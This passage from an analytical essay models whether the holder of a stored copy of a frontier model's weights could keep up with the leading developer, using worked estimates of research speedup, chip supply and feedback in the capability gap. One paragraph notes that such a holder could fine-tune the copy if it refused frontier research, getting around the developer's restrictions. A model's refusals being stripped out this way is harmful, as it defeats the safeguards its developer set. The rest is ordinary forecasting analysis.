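Suppose the frontier would gain 15 points a year without help from AI, half from research and half from growing computation. The leader's newest model makes research three times as fast, so the leader gains 30 points a year. The holder starts level with the leader and has equally good staff, but its older copy makes research only 1.5 times as fast. Chips account for about two-thirds of the cost of developing a model, so a holder with a tenth of the leader's chips would do roughly 0.1^(2/3), or about a fifth, as much research.

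| Holder's position | Holder's gain per year | Growth of the gap per year |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the copy but trains nothing | 0 points | 30 points |
| Has a tenth of the leader's chips and can't add more | 2 points | 28 points |
| Has a tenth of the leader's chips and adds more at the same rate | 10 points | 20 points |
| Has as many chips as the leader | 19 points | 11 points |
| Has as many chips and an equally good model | 30 points | 0 points |

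In this example, the copy is almost useless for keeping up if its holder has a small, fixed supply of chips, however good the copy's suggestions are. A holder with as many chips as the leader still falls behind because its AI researcher is worse. To keep pace, a holder would need both as many chips and as good an AI researcher as the leader, which would make it a second leader.

The gap can also grow faster as it widens, as in Sytsma's cases with a positive *a*. By the lower of two rough estimates based on Anthropic's models, each additional ECI point makes research about 4% more productive. If research contributes 7.5 points a year, each point of the gap widens it by another 0.3 points a year. Without any leakage, this effect alone would double the gap in a little over two years. If research were three times as fast, the doubling would take about nine months.

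Leakage can offset this feedback, and currently seems to do so for open-weight developers, whose gap to the frontier has stayed within a limited range. A holder who still receives new papers, open-weight models and experienced staff benefits in the same way, but would have nothing to counter the feedback if cut off from these sources.

To train a successor, the holder also needs data, training code, tasks for reinforcement learning and people who have done it before, none of which come with the weights. In *AI 2027*, the thieves had already stolen much of this knowledge, but an archivist with a copy of the weights and a few servers does not have it.

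A stored copy has one advantage over access to a newer model, because the developer can't restrict how the holder uses it. AI Futures Notes reports that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its public models for frontier AI research. The holder of a stored copy could still use it for that research, and could fine-tune it if it refused. An older stored copy may therefore be more useful than the best models to a follower barred from using them for this research.

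The copy is most useful for research in its first months, when it is still close to the leader's current model. A holder who wants to keep up should therefore start training a successor immediately, and must finish each new model about as quickly as the leader does. If the leader takes three months per model and the holder takes a year, the holder will do most of its research with an assistant several generations behind the leader's.
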